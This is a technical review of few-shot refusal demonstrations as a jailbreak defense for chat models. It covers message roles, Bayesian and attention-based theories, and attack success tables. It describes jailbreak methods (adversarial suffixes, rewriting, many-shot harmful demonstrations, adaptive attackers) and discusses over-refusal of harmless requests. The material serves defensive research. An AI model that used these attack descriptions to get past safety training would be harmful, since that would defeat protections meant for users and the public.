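# Few-shot refusal demonstrations as a defense against jailbreaks

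## What refusal examples are and how they are placed before a request

A refusal demonstration is a short example exchange in a language model's input in which a user asks for something harmful and the assistant declines. A developer can put one or more of these exchanges before a real user's message in the hope that the model will decline harmful requests more often. *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (Wei et al., 2023) named this method in-context defense, or ICD. It changes only the text that the model receives, so it requires no retraining or access to the model's internals.

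ICD builds on protections that the model already has. After its first stage of training, a language model predicts text and has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Its developer then trains it further, usually on ratings of its answers, until it helps with ordinary requests and refuses many harmful ones. Researchers call a model "aligned" or "safety-trained" after this second stage. Under OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public document on how its models should behave, a model should obey users and the developers who build on it, except where a request falls into a category that calls for refusal or for "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as it safely can.

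A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to comply with a request it would usually refuse if asked plainly. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a fictional frame, some add strings of characters found by a search program, and some work up to the harmful point over several messages. In In-Context Defense (ICD), the developer puts examples of the model's usual behavior, refusing plain harmful requests, before the disguised one.

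The examples work through in-context learning, in which a model changes its behavior in response to examples in its input while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay the same. For instance, a model shown three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word alone, will usually translate the fourth into French without being told to. The effect lasts only while the examples stay in the input. Researchers call each example a shot, so a 2-shot prompt contains two examples and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

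### Who writes which part of the input

A chat model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role label. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2024) listed the roles as "platform" for messages OpenAI adds, "developer" for the builder of the application, "user" for the end user, "assistant" for text the model generates, and "tool" for the output of other programs. The developer role was formerly called "system", and many research papers still use "system message" or "system prompt" for the developer's standing instructions.

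According to the same document, the application always sets the role labels, never the model. The model usually keeps no memory between calls, so the application resends the entire list, including old answers, at each turn. An assistant message is therefore normally something the model generated earlier, but the list contains no proof that the model wrote it. ICD depends on a developer being able to write an answer by hand, label it "assistant", and have the model process it much as it would its own earlier words.

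In a customer-facing product, the developer controls the system message and assembles the message list, while the end user controls only the text of the user messages. A user can type a made-up dialogue, including the model's answers, but it all arrives inside a user message. People who call the model directly through its API assemble the list themselves, so they can write assistant messages too. A company that sells direct access to a model therefore can't assume that its refusal examples are the only invented turns in the input.

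Roles also carry different amounts of authority. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "Chain of Command", a framework for deciding which instructions apply, and the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* gives the order as platform, developer, user, guideline, untrusted text. Assistant messages have no separate place in that order, so under this scheme a refusal demonstration gives the model no instruction and, if it works, does so as an example.

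### From a set of harmful requests to a finished prompt

In Wei and colleagues' procedure, the developer does the first two steps once, in advance, and the application repeats the last step for every request.

1. Collect *k* harmful requests in plain wording: x₁, x₂, …, xₖ.
2. Send each one to a safety-trained model, with no attack text around it, and keep the refusals that come back: y₁, y₂, …, yₖ.
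3. When a user's request x arrives, send the model the list [x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x] in place of x alone, and pass the answer back to the user.

Without refusal examples, the application draws its answer y to a request x from p(y | x). When k examples are placed before the request, it draws from p(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x), where each xᵢ is an example request and yᵢ is its refusal. The model's weights stay the same.

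In step 2, the developer sends the requests without an attack because a jailbreak could make the model comply, and the developer would then store a harmful demonstration (an example in which the assistant complies) as part of the defense. Even with plain requests, it makes sense to read the *k* answers before storing them, since one accidental compliance would go into every later conversation. The developer could also write the refusals by hand, but a model's answers have the kind of wording models use when they refuse.

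Step 3 does not test whether x is dangerous. The same examples come before both the harmless request and the jailbreak, and the model has to treat the two differently on its own.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, give an example pair in which the request is "How can I bypass system security checks?" and the refusal is "Sorry, I can't help you. Please follow security guidelines." Suppose a broadband company runs a help-desk chatbot, and a customer types "How do I reset the password on my router?" A one-shot ICD prompt for this customer consists of four messages. The first is a system message with the company's usual instructions, for instance "You are a support assistant for broadband customers." Then come a user message with the question about bypassing security checks, an assistant message with the refusal, and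 a user message with the router question. The model generates the next assistant message, which should explain how to reset the password. The customer sees only the router question and its answer.

The pair adds sixteen words to the prompt. A second shot would add another user message and assistant message between the refusal and the router question, so a *k*-shot prompt has 2*k* + 1 messages, plus any system message.

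If the customer is an attacker, the last message contains a jailbreak instead. The defender hopes that an example of refusing a short, plain request will lead the model to refuse the jailbreak too, even though it may be much longer, is disguised, and is often about a different subject.

Chen and colleagues' method, SafeEnd, instead appends the pair after the user's request, at the end of the input. They report that the position matters a great deal once an attacker has filled the input with harmful demonstrations.

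### Real turns and pasted text

In the help-desk prompt, the example refusal is a real assistant turn, a separate message with its own role label. A developer can also write the same exchange as plain text inside the system message, under a heading such as "Examples of how to respond", with the speaker's name at the start of each line. The two prompts look nearly alike to a person, but the model receives different input. Before the model processes a list of messages, software converts the list into one long string and puts special markers at the boundaries between roles. These are the same markers that surrounded the assistant's answers during the model's chat training. An example pasted into the system message doesn't get its own markers, because the software treats it as part of that message and its speaker labels as ordinary text.

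Adding the demonstrations as real turns requires an interface that accepts a whole list of messages, including assistant messages that the model never generated. Wei and colleagues present this as a light requirement, because ICD needs only the conversation API (the programming interface through which an application exchanges messages with a model) and no change to the system message. That is fair for developers with API access, as long as the provider accepts invented assistant turns. Someone who builds a chatbot through a product that offers only a box for custom instructions can't add turns and has to paste the demonstrations into the box. A developer who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can do either, but has to use the role markers that the model was trained on.

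Pasting refusal examples into the system message may give them more weight, because under OpenAI's ordering, text there carries the developer's authority and an assistant turn does not. But pasting may also help attackers, because end users can type speaker labels into their own messages too. An attacker's invented compliances then have the same form as the developer's refusals and differ only in position. Whether the advantage outweighs the weakness has to be tested. A result for real turns may not hold for pasted text, so a claim about "few-shot refusals" is hard to judge without knowing which of the two the experimenters used.

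*Source code for panda_guard.role.defenses.icl* (2024), part of PandaGuard, an open-source package for testing jailbreak defenses, adds refusal examples as real conversation turns. The default is one pair consisting of a request for a program that exploits software vulnerabilities and a two-sentence refusal that gives an ethical reason. A developer can replace the pair with a list of any length. The function that applies the defense takes the conversation as a list of messages and first confirms that it is the user's turn. It then inserts the examples directly after the first message if that message's role is "system", and at the front of the conversation otherwise.

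A deployer who copies this code could easily miss three of its behaviors. The function puts the pair at the start of the conversation, not directly before the newest request, so in a long chat many messages can separate it from that request. The function also doesn't check whether the pair is already there, so if an application saves the returned list as its conversation history and passes it through the function again at each turn, the history gains another copy every time. Finally, the function checks only for the literal label "system". If a list opens with a message under the newer label "developer", the function puts the examples before the developer's instructions instead of after them.

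### The claims for the method

Wei and colleagues posted their paper in October 2023 and revised it in May 2024. It has since appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, with Ang Li and Yichuan Mo as further authors. Chen and colleagues cite the journal version with the year 2026, and Mo's own publication list gives the same journal and year. Mo also writes there that Anthropic has adopted the work at scale, but gives no reference and doesn't specify whether this means the defense or the attack that the paper also describes. The remark is therefore poor evidence that anyone relies on ICD in a product. In the abstract of the journal version, Wei and colleagues are confident about the method's prospects and write of "robust safeguards for real-world deployment".

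"Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations" introduced In-Context Defense (ICD) with the claims that it is model-agnostic, adds at most 2% overhead, and doesn't reduce the model's normal usefulness. All three claims need testing. "Model-agnostic" could mean that developers can install ICD on any model, or that ICD lowers harmful compliance on any model. The first is nearly true by definition, provided the model's interface accepts the messages. Results on models from 2023 and 2024 can't establish the second for models with later safety training.

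The relative overhead depends on how long the demonstrations, requests and answers are. Sixteen extra words add little to a long document and a long answer, but they are a large share of the input when customers type one-line questions, and ten long demonstrations add more than one short one. The demonstrations could also affect harmless requests. Every example in an ICD prompt ends in a refusal, and none shows the assistant helping with a harmless question, so a model could learn to refuse requests in general rather than only harmful ones. It might then refuse the customer's question about router passwords, which comes just after the assistant has turned down a question about security checks.

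Attackers can also use in-context learning. In the same paper, Wei and colleagues describe an attack that puts harmful demonstrations before the request, which makes the model more likely to comply. They tested their defense against this attack as well. Attackers have since developed many-shot attacks, which fill a long input with dozens or hundreds of harmful demonstrations. Chen and colleagues tested ICD with ten refusal examples against one of these attacks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. It lowered the attack success rate (the share of harmful test requests that get a harmful answer) only from 63.5% to 55.0%.

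A developer considering ICD has four questions to answer. The first is how much it reduces harmful compliance on their model against the jailbreaks people actually use. The second is whether a written instruction to refuse harmful requests, with no examples, would work as well. Adding examples to an existing instruction may not help, because Wang and colleagues (2026) found that refusal examples strengthened safety prompts that assign the model a role but weakened those that describe a task. The third question is whether attackers can outweigh the developer's examples with their own, and the fourth is how much the defense worsens responses to harmless requests. The last two have to be answered together, because the natural response to an attacker with many examples is to add more refusals, and those also go before harmless requests.

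## Why a few refusals can change the next answer

A developer who uses ICD expects a refusal demonstration about bypassing security checks to affect requests on other subjects too, such as forged documents or stolen cars. Researchers have proposed three explanations of how it could. The first is that the demonstrations are evidence about what kind of conversation the model is continuing. The second adds that they compete with the developer's written instructions for the model's attention. The third compares them to a short burst of extra training. These explanations imply different choices about how many demonstrations to use, what to put in them and where to place them.

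### The mixture model

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* describes a language model as a mixture of two probability distributions over text:

P = λP_H + (1−λ)P_S

P_H is a harmful distribution, under which compliance with harmful requests is likely, and P_S is a safe one, under which refusal is likely. λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the harmful distribution. Safety training lowers λ, but Wei and colleagues doubt that it can reach exactly zero, partly because the training text contains toxic material. The mixture describes only the model's behavior, so the two distributions need not correspond to separate parts inside it.

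Someone who opens an unlabeled transcript and finds three refusals in a row will expect the fourth answer to be a refusal as well. The mixture model turns that expectation into arithmetic, with the help of three assumptions:

- Both distributions give each request the same probability, so only the answers are evidence about which distribution produced the text.
- Each distribution answers a request in the same way whatever came before it. Examples can shift weight from one distribution to the other but can't change either one.
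- The distributions are easy to tell apart. For some number Δ above zero, the safe distribution's most likely answer to a harmful request is more than e^Δ times as probable under the safe distribution as under the harmful one. The same holds in reverse for the harmful distribution's most likely answer.

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives the effect of k refusals. Before any examples, the odds of the harmful distribution are λ/(1−λ). Each refusal multiplies those odds by its probability under the harmful distribution divided by its probability under the safe one, and that ratio is at most e^(−Δ). After k refusals:

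odds of the harmful distribution ≤ λ/(1−λ) × e^(−kΔ)

With Δ = 2, each refusal cuts the odds to about a seventh of what they were, or less.

Wei and colleagues use this to prove a theorem about risk, by which they mean the expected harmfulness of the answer on a scale from 0 to 1. To bring the risk on a harmful request within ε of the safe distribution's own risk, it is enough to supply

k ≥ (1/Δ)(ln 2 + ln 1/(1−λ) + ln 1/ε)

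refusals. With 1/λ in place of 1/(1−λ), the same formula gives the number of harmful demonstrations that brings the risk within ε of the harmful distribution's.

With λ = 0.01, Δ = 2 and ε = 0.01, the bracket for refusals is 0.69 + 0.01 + 4.61 = 5.31. Half of that is about 2.65, so three refusals suffice. For harmful demonstrations, the bracket is 0.69 + 4.61 + 4.61 = 9.91, so the attacker needs five. Wei and colleagues note that this asymmetry fits their experiments, which used one or two refusals for the defense and up to 20 harmful demonstrations for the attack.

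The example also exposes a weakness in the theorem. With λ = 0.01, the model's risk exceeds the safe distribution's by at most 0.01 even with no examples, which is already within ε, so the three refusals aren't needed. The theorem overstates the number because its proof bounds the remaining gap by 2/(1−λ) × e^(−kΔ), which drops the small factor λ that Bayes' rule would keep. The attacker's five demonstrations are closer to the number actually needed. If each harmful demonstration multiplies the odds by exactly e², four of them raise the harmful distribution's probability from 1% to about 97%, and the fifth takes it past 99%. In this theoretical model, then, a defender needs few refusals mainly because a safety-trained model has very little left to correct when asked plainly.

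### What the mixture model leaves out

Developers use ICD to defend against jailbreaks, but the theorem doesn't model them. If both distributions give every request the same probability, the wording of a request can't change the odds between them. The two natural ways to add jailbreaks to the model lead to opposite conclusions about the defense.

If a jailbreak raises the odds of the harmful distribution to 4 to 1, the chance of a harmful answer is 80%. With Δ = 2, one refusal lowers that chance to about 35%, two to 7% and three to 1%, so ICD would work well. But a jailbreak might instead draw harmful answers from the safe distribution, for instance because the disguised request looks nothing like those that safety training covered. Refusals can only lower the risk to the safe distribution's level, which is high in this case, so adding more doesn't help. Wei and colleagues don't estimate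 λ or Δ for any model, and a developer can't use the theorem to determine which kind of jailbreak they face.

A second gap is that the mixture model predicts the same answer however a developer arranges the examples, because multiplication gives the same product in any order. In real models, the order can change the answer. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed that a model given examples infers a hidden concept that they share, and later Bayesian accounts build on this idea. But order made a difference in their own experiments on a small synthetic dataset. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) tests the idea through the martingale property. Roughly, a learner with this property makes the same prediction on average whether or not it first fills in missing examples with its own guesses.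 Any learner that ignores order must have this property, and the paper reports violations in leading model families of the time.

The mixture model also treats every refusal as new evidence, so ten near-copies of one refusal multiply the odds by e^(−10Δ) or less. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fits a Bayesian model in which evidence accumulates more slowly. In this model, the logarithm of the odds changes in proportion to N^(1−α), where N is the number of examples and α is a constant estimated from the data. If α were 0.5, four examples would count as two and a hundred as ten.

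They tested the rule on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by showing it up to 128 example answers that fitted a persona such as "narcissist" and then asking it more yes-or-no questions. The probability of a persona-matching answer followed an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, quickly near 50%, and then leveling off. The fitted model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with held-out results. None of the tasks involved refusing a request, so the value of α for refusals remains unknown.

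Even with the simpler fixed-step rule, the S-shape affects how to read a table of attack success rates. A refusal that cuts the odds of success to a seventh lowers a 50% success rate to 12%, but a 99% rate only to 93%. The same defense therefore looks strong against a middling attack and nearly useless against a very good one, even though it reduces the odds by the same factor in both cases.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, relaxed the equal-evidence assumption differently. They multiplied the number of examples by a fitted efficiency coefficient, because some examples are more informative than others. In small models trained on synthetic data, the coefficient rose roughly with the length of each example. They then fitted several formulas to the first 5% of each learning curve and predicted the rest. The Bayesian formula predicted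 best, with a normalized error of 0.049 against 0.062 for a power law, although a logistic curve fitted slightly better when they used all the data.

Their comparison of Llama 3.1 8B before and after its instruction and safety training bears more directly on the mixture model. The training lowered the starting probability of harmful behavior (λ in Wei and colleagues' notation) but not the model's ability to pick that behavior up from examples (Δ). Since λ enters the theorem only through a logarithm, an attacker can offset a tenfold reduction in λ with little more than one extra demonstration when Δ = 2. The same result is somewhat encouraging for the defender, because it suggests that a safety-trained model still easily learns both refusals and compliances from context.

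The mixture model also predicts that ICD causes no over-refusal (refusal of harmless requests). Under its assumptions, examples can't change the safe distribution, which still answers harmless requests as before, so shifting weight toward it does no damage to those requests. This prediction deserves suspicion because it depends on assumptions that rule out a general habit of refusing, which such a prompt might teach.

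### Roles, tasks and attention

In most products, the input contains both the examples and a written instruction. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) find that examples strengthen a role prompt but weaken a task prompt, and they try to explain why. Their role prompt begins "You are a safe, helpful, and harmless AI assistant", and their task prompt begins "Your task is to provide helpful, accurate, and safe responses".

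For the role prompt they use Bayes' rule, with many possible hidden concepts θ in place of two distributions:

P(θ | examples) ∝ P(θ) × P(y₁ | x₁, θ) × … × P(yₖ | xₖ, θ)

The role prompt concentrates the starting probabilities P(θ) on concepts that fit an assistant. Refusals are far more probable under a safe concept than under an unsafe one, so adding refusal demonstrations to the prompt makes the safe concept more probable.

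Wang and colleagues argue that adding examples makes a model follow the task prompt's instruction less reliably because the examples draw attention away from it. When a transformer language model processes a token (a word or part of a word), each of its attention units assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, so adding text reduces the weight on earlier text unless the new text receives almost none. Wang and colleagues estimate that the instruction's expected share is on the order of L₀/(L₀ + L_F), where L₀ is the length of the instruction and L_F is the length of the examples. A 30-token instruction followed by 90 tokens of examples would keep about a quarter of the weight.

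Wang and colleagues present all of this as theorems and propositions. Theorem 1, the formula above, does have a valid proof. It is Bayes' rule, and it holds for any learner that meets their assumption about hidden concepts, which they borrow from Xie and colleagues. Whether a language model meets that assumption is an empirical question. Lemma 4, an upper limit on how evenly attention can spread, is also correct, but the limit rises with the length of the input whether or not attention actually spreads out.

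The theorems meant to explain why role prompts and task prompts differ are heuristics. Theorem 5, the attention-share formula, would follow if all tokens received about the same score, and the proof gives no reason to think they do. Wang and colleagues instead cite the "lost in the middle" effect, the finding that models retrieve facts less reliably from the middle of a long input, and argue that the examples push the task instruction toward the middle. But they define the input as the system prompt, then the examples, then the request, so the instruction stays at the start however many examples follow it. Theorem 7, under which the earliest tokens gain extra influence from layer to layer, has only a proof sketch. They use it to explain why a role prompt holds up, but a task prompt in the same position should gain the same influence.

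The Bayesian half of the argument has a similar problem, since nothing in it is specific to roles. If the task prompt replaced the role prompt, refusals would still raise the probability of the safe concept. Comparing the two prompts doesn't isolate the effect of the role either, because the full text of each also tells the model to refuse harmful requests.

Under a task prompt, refusal examples lowered safety more on average than harmless question-and-answer examples did. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the refusal examples being longer, but in the one sample of each kind that they print, the refusal is shorter, at 22 words against 25 for a question about the capital of France. They always used three examples, so they did not test their prediction that the effects grow with the number of examples. Averaged over their four datasets, examples also slightly lowered safety under the role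 prompt. In their limitations section, they call their explanations "hypotheses" and suggest that studying the model's attention would give stronger confirmation. For now, the idea that examples distract a model from its instructions is plausible, but the mathematics adds little to it.

### Examples as small training steps

Chen and colleagues start from fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further on a small set of examples. For each example, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the desired answer more probable. They argue that examples in the input have nearly the same effect on the model's internal state, even though they don't change the weights. They draw on earlier theory in which each token of context acts like a small, temporary change to the weights of a layer.

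Write Z(x) for the model's internal representation of a request x, the list of numbers that it computes while processing the request. Let L be the training loss, which is low when the model gives the example's answer a high probability. For N examples, Chen and colleagues write the change in the representation as

ΔZ(x) ≈ −(η/N) × Σᵢ ∇Z(x) ∇L(example i)

where η is a step size and ∇ marks the slope with respect to the weights. In words, the representation of the request moves as it would if the developer had taken one small training step on the average of the examples. Harmful demonstrations should move it toward compliance and refusals toward refusal.

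They looked for the movement in two open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. First they ran a balanced set of harmful and harmless prompts through each model and found the two directions along which its internal states varied most, which largely separated the harmful prompts from the harmless ones. Then they placed 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 harmful demonstrations before a fixed harmful request and plotted the model's state at the last token along those two directions. With one demonstration, the points sat among the harmful prompts, and the model refused. With 16, the points formed a separate cluster on the harmless side, and the clusters for 2, 4 and 8 lay between the two in order.

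This experiment is the most direct look inside a model in any of the three accounts, and it makes a gradual shift more believable than a sudden switch. It is weaker evidence that the shift works like training. Chen and colleagues describe the path as near-linear, but the number of demonstrations doubles at each step, so evenly spaced clusters would mean that each extra demonstration has less effect than the one before. A model updating its odds by Bayes' rule could produce the same pattern. The experiment also tested only harmful demonstrations, so the claim that refusals push the representation back the other way is an inference from the formula.

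The formula uses a first-order approximation, which keeps only the part of the change proportional to the step size. This is reasonable for a tiny step, but 16 demonstrations that move a request from one cluster to another may not amount to one. The derivation also defines the changed representation as the result of a training step, so it doesn't show whether the examples cause such a step. Chen and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations section that the approximation misses architectural details and differences in how developers align their models.

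Chen and colleagues also treat the number of examples inconsistently. In their formula for real fine-tuning on harmful data, they add up the steps for all N examples, so more examples move the model further. In their formula for the representation, they divide by N. Unless the step size grows with N, sixteen similar examples then move the request's representation no further than one does, which contradicts the growth they set out to explain.

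Chen and colleagues propose a "gradient asymmetry" to explain how a single refusal could offset many harmful demonstrations. They argue that safety training maps a huge variety of harmful requests onto a narrow set of refusals, so one example of refusing produces a large, concentrated correction. They report no measurement of its size. With the loss they use, training steps shrink as the desired answer becomes more probable, and a safety-trained model is already very likely to refuse a plain harmful request. Without harmful demonstrations, a refusal should therefore change the model's behavior very little. It could have more effect after harmful demonstrations have made refusing less likely, which is the situation the defense was designed for.

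Bigelow and colleagues gave the model examples and also "steered" it by adding a fixed vector to its internal state while it ran. On their account, steering changes the starting odds, examples supply evidence, and the two effects add on a logarithmic scale. A shift in the model's internal representation and a shift in the Bayesian odds could then be two descriptions of one process. If so, the mixture model and the training-step account are partly compatible and are best compared by their specific predictions.

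### Where the predictions differ

A developer can test the mixture model's prediction about the number of examples by measuring the attack success rate (ASR) with 0, 1, 2 and 4 refusals and plotting its log-odds, ln(ASR/(1−ASR)), against the number of refusals. If every refusal carries equal weight, the points fall on a straight line, as with success rates of 50%, 12%, 2% and about 0.03%. Under Bigelow and colleagues' rule, the line flattens as refusals accumulate. Wang and colleagues expect it to keep falling under a role prompt and to turn upward under a task prompt. The training-step formula predicts that the line keeps falling if the steps add up and barely falls after the first refusal if they average out.

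The accounts also differ on what the examples should contain. In the mixture model, the subject of a refusal matters only through Δ, which measures how clearly the refusal separates the two distributions, so a refusal about security checks can protect against a request about forged documents. Harmless questions with ordinary answers have no effect if both distributions make those answers equally likely. Wang and colleagues expect harmless examples to help a role prompt as well, but to hurt a task prompt roughly in proportion to the examples' length. In the training-step account, the subject should matter, because a step on one example changes the response to a request only to the extent that both depend on the same weights. Refusals on subjects close to the attack should then work better than refusals on distant ones, which would favor choosing examples for each request over using one fixed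 set.

Moving the same refusal to different positions in the input is the sharpest test of these explanations, because nothing else changes. The mixture model predicts no difference. Wang and colleagues expect early text to have the most influence, which favors putting the refusal at the start. Chen and colleagues put it at the end, right before the answer, and found that placement matters a great deal under many-shot attack, which is evidence against the mixture model.

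Their formula doesn't predict that finding either, because it adds the harmful shift and the safe shift, and the sum is the same in either order. A refusal placed after the request also can't change the model's representation of the request, because each token in these models draws only on what came before it. Any effect the late refusal has must therefore occur where the answer begins.

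## How far harmful compliance falls, and how to measure it

Wei and colleagues made the first measurements of ICD in 2023, testing GPT-4 and three open-weight models with about seven billion weights each (Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-7B). They took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a public list of about 500 short requests that a safety-trained model should refuse. For the defense, they picked one or two requests at random from the same list and paired each with Vicuna's refusal. They reported the average ASR over three runs.

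A program and a judge model each checked whether an attack had worked. The program looked for refusal phrases such as "I cannot". The judge was a version of Llama-13B that the makers of the HarmBench test suite had fine-tuned to recognize harmful answers. When the two disagreed, a person decided.

Wei and colleagues used four attacks. In the transferred suffix attack, a search program finds a string of characters that breaks other models, and the attacker adds it to requests for the target. In the rewriting attack, a second language model keeps rephrasing the request until the target complies. The other two are white-box attacks, in which a search program reads the target's internal numbers to find text to add to the request. The suffix search puts this text after the request, and the preamble search puts it before. Both were adaptive attacks, meaning they were tuned with the defense in place,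 because the refusal examples stayed in the input during the search.

Each cell below gives the ASR in percent with no refusal examples, then with one, then with two.

| Model | Transferred suffix | Rewriting | Suffix search (adaptive) | Preamble search (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 60 → 12 → 4 | 59 → 51 → 48 | 95 → 81 → 75 | 91 → 86 → 81 |
| Llama-2-7B | 21 → 0 → 0 | 26 → 16 → 2 | 38 → 26 → 20 | 54 → 36 → 27 |
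| Qwen-7B | 35 → 22 → 21 | 43 → 14 → 12 | 63 → 38 → 24 | 55 → 47 → 23 |
| GPT-4 | 1 → 0 → 0 | 20 → 8 → 2 | not possible | not possible |

With the transferred suffix and rewriting attacks, two refusal demonstrations brought the ASR to 4% or less in five of eight tests, although GPT-4 had started at 1% in one of them. Against the adaptive searches, no model's ASR fell below 20%. The average ASR fell from 65% to 40% for the suffix search and from 67% to 44% for the preamble search, so an attacker with access to the model's internals still succeeded about two times in five.

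### Why the results vary so much

Vicuna complied with about 60% of requests under both the transferred suffix attack and the rewriting attack. Two refusal demonstrations cut compliance to 4% under the suffix attack, but only to 48% under the rewriting attack. A suffix attack leaves the plain request in the input, so the input still resembles the requests in the demonstrations. A rewriting attack replaces the plain request with one whose purpose is harder to recognize. In the mixture model, the suffix may only shift the odds toward harmful answers, while a rewritten request may draw a harmful answer even from the safe distribution.

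Qwen doesn't fit this explanation. Two refusal demonstrations helped it more against rewriting (43% to 12%) than against the transferred suffix (35% to 21%). Wei and colleagues didn't investigate the difference. A developer can't assume that an attack that ICD stops on one model will fail on another.

Safety training probably matters as well. Without any attack, Vicuna complied with only 1% of AdvBench requests, so it had learned to refuse plain ones. But its makers had fine-tuned it from Llama 2 without much attention to safety, and it may be worse at recognizing disguised requests. The chat version of Llama-2-7B had more safety training, and two refusal demonstrations cut its compliance under the rewriting attack from 26% to 2%.

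Each added refusal seems to have less effect than the one before. Odds can be compared in 12 of the 14 combinations of model and attack, where all three rates are above zero. In nine of those 12, the second refusal cut the odds of success by a smaller factor than the first. For Vicuna under the transferred suffix attack, the first refusal cut the odds by a factor of 11 and the second by a factor of about 3. This pattern fits Bigelow and colleagues' rule of diminishing returns better than the assumption that every refusal counts equally, but the evidence is weak because the published rates are whole percentages and the lowest ones depend on a few requests.

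### Weak points in the original tests

Wei and colleagues drew the examples and the test requests from the same list. Direct leakage is a minor problem, since including one or two test requests in the prompt would shift an ASR by less than half a point. The similarity between examples and test requests matters more. AdvBench requests are short, blunt and alike in style, so a refusal of one may transfer to the others more easily than to a real attacker's requests. A fairer test would take the examples from one source and the requests from another.

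The adaptive searches also ran for only 100 steps each. Other researchers gave the same suffix search 200 steps per request, and 500 when they wanted a suffix that would transfer to other models. An attacker who keeps the best result can't do worse by searching longer, so 40% is a lower limit on what this attack can achieve against two refusal demonstrations. The searches ran for the same number of steps with and without the defense, so the comparison is fair, but it doesn't show whether the defense stops the attack or only delays it.

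Averaging over three runs reduces the effect of which examples happened to be chosen. But the published tables give only the averages, so a reader can't tell whether one pair of refusals worked much better than another.

### What other groups found

Two groups tested ICD within months of its publication as a baseline for their own defenses. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested six attacks on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B. On Vicuna, ICD lowered the ASR of the suffix attack from 100% to 70%, the preamble attack from 88% to 80%, and the rewriting attack from 88% to 54%. The original results with two refusals were similar, at 75%, 81% and 48%. An attack that wraps the request in layers of fiction succeeded every time with or without ICD. Across all six attacks, Vicuna's average ASR fell from 83% to 65%. Llama-2's ASR was 0% on every attack with ICD, and at most 32% without it.

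Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Defending LLMs against Jailbreaking Attacks via Backtranslation*, tested a single refusal demonstration, kept out of the test data, on 50 AdvBench requests with GPT-4 as the judge. They report defense success rates, which are 100% minus the ASR. Converted to ASR, their results for the suffix attack fell from 92% to 36% on Vicuna-13B and from 34% to 0% on Llama-2-13B, while those for the preamble attack on Vicuna fell only from 96% to 78%.

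For Llama-2-13B under the preamble attack, the same tables imply that ICD raised the ASR from 60% to 81%. This is probably a misprint, at least in part, because with 50 requests every rate must be an even percentage. The result needs to be replicated before anyone uses it as evidence for or against ICD.

### Attackers who know about the defense

In their most useful experiment, Wang, Shi and colleagues ran the rewriting attack in two ways. In one, the attacker developed prompts against the undefended model, and the researchers then tested them on the defended model. In the other, the attacker developed them against the defended model from the start.

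| Model | ASR, no defense | ASR with one refusal, attacker unaware | ASR with one refusal, attacker aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 92% | 30% | 88% |
| Llama-2-13B | 36% | 4% | 22% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 64% | 2% | 20% |

On Vicuna, the defense appears to prevent two thirds of successful attacks when the attacker is unaware of it, but almost none when the attacker can adapt to it. On GPT-3.5-turbo, it kept most of its benefit even against an adapting attacker. That attacker needed only to send requests and read the answers, as any chatbot customer can, and had no need for access to the model's internals or the refusal examples.

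This may explain why ICD lowered the rewriting attack's ASR on Vicuna-7B by 11 points in the original tests but by 34 points in Xu and colleagues' tests. If Wei and colleagues let the attacker query the defended model, their small reduction would match the result for the aware attacker. But they also report a fall from 26% to 2% on Llama-2, which looks more like the result for the unaware attacker, so the explanation remains a guess.

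A test of in-context defense (ICD) should keep the refusal examples in the input while the attack develops its prompts. The attack should get the same budget with and without the defense, and the test should report the attack success rate (ASR) at several budgets, such as 100, 300 and 1,000 steps. If the ASR against the defended model is still rising at the largest budget, the final figure depends mostly on when the tester stopped. Replaying a published collection of attack prompts is easier and still useful, since many real attackers copy prompts from the internet, but it only estimates protection against attackers who don't adapt their prompts to the defense.

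### Newer models

ICD remains a common baseline in newer work. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defenses, tested it on Llama-3.1-8B against nine attacks using AdvBench requests. GPT-5-mini served as the judge, supplemented by a manual check. With ICD, the ASR averaged 20%, ranging from 0% on three attacks to 66% on the strongest. In *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval* (2025), a retrieval method that supplied four safety examples brought the average ASR below 10% on Llama-3.1, Qwen and Mistral models.

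*PandaGuard* (Shen, Zhao et al., 2025) reports the largest comparison, with 19 attacks on 49 models. It includes ICD, but presents the results for individual defenses as charts and gives no exact figure for ICD in the text. Taken together, the defenses cut the ASR by about a third to a half, with larger reductions on models that started out more vulnerable. With no defense, Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o had ASRs below 3%, while DeepSeek-R1 and the small Qwen3-1.7B were above 20%. Newer models weren't reliably safer, and Qwen3 sometimes did worse than Qwen2.5.

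The newest models with published ICD results appear to be those in *Break Me If You Can* (2026), which include GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from late 2025. ICD lowered the average ASR of that paper's attack by only 12.1 points, to 82.6%, though this cut the odds of success nearly fourfold. *DoubtProbe*, published in June 2026, used ICD as a baseline on Qwen2.5-72B, a model from 2024.

As of early October 2026, there seems to be no published test of ICD on a model released this year. Older results suggest that ICD helps against most attacks that weren't adapted to it, but they vary too much between models to predict how much it would help a new one. Anyone who deploys it on a new model therefore has to measure the effect themselves.

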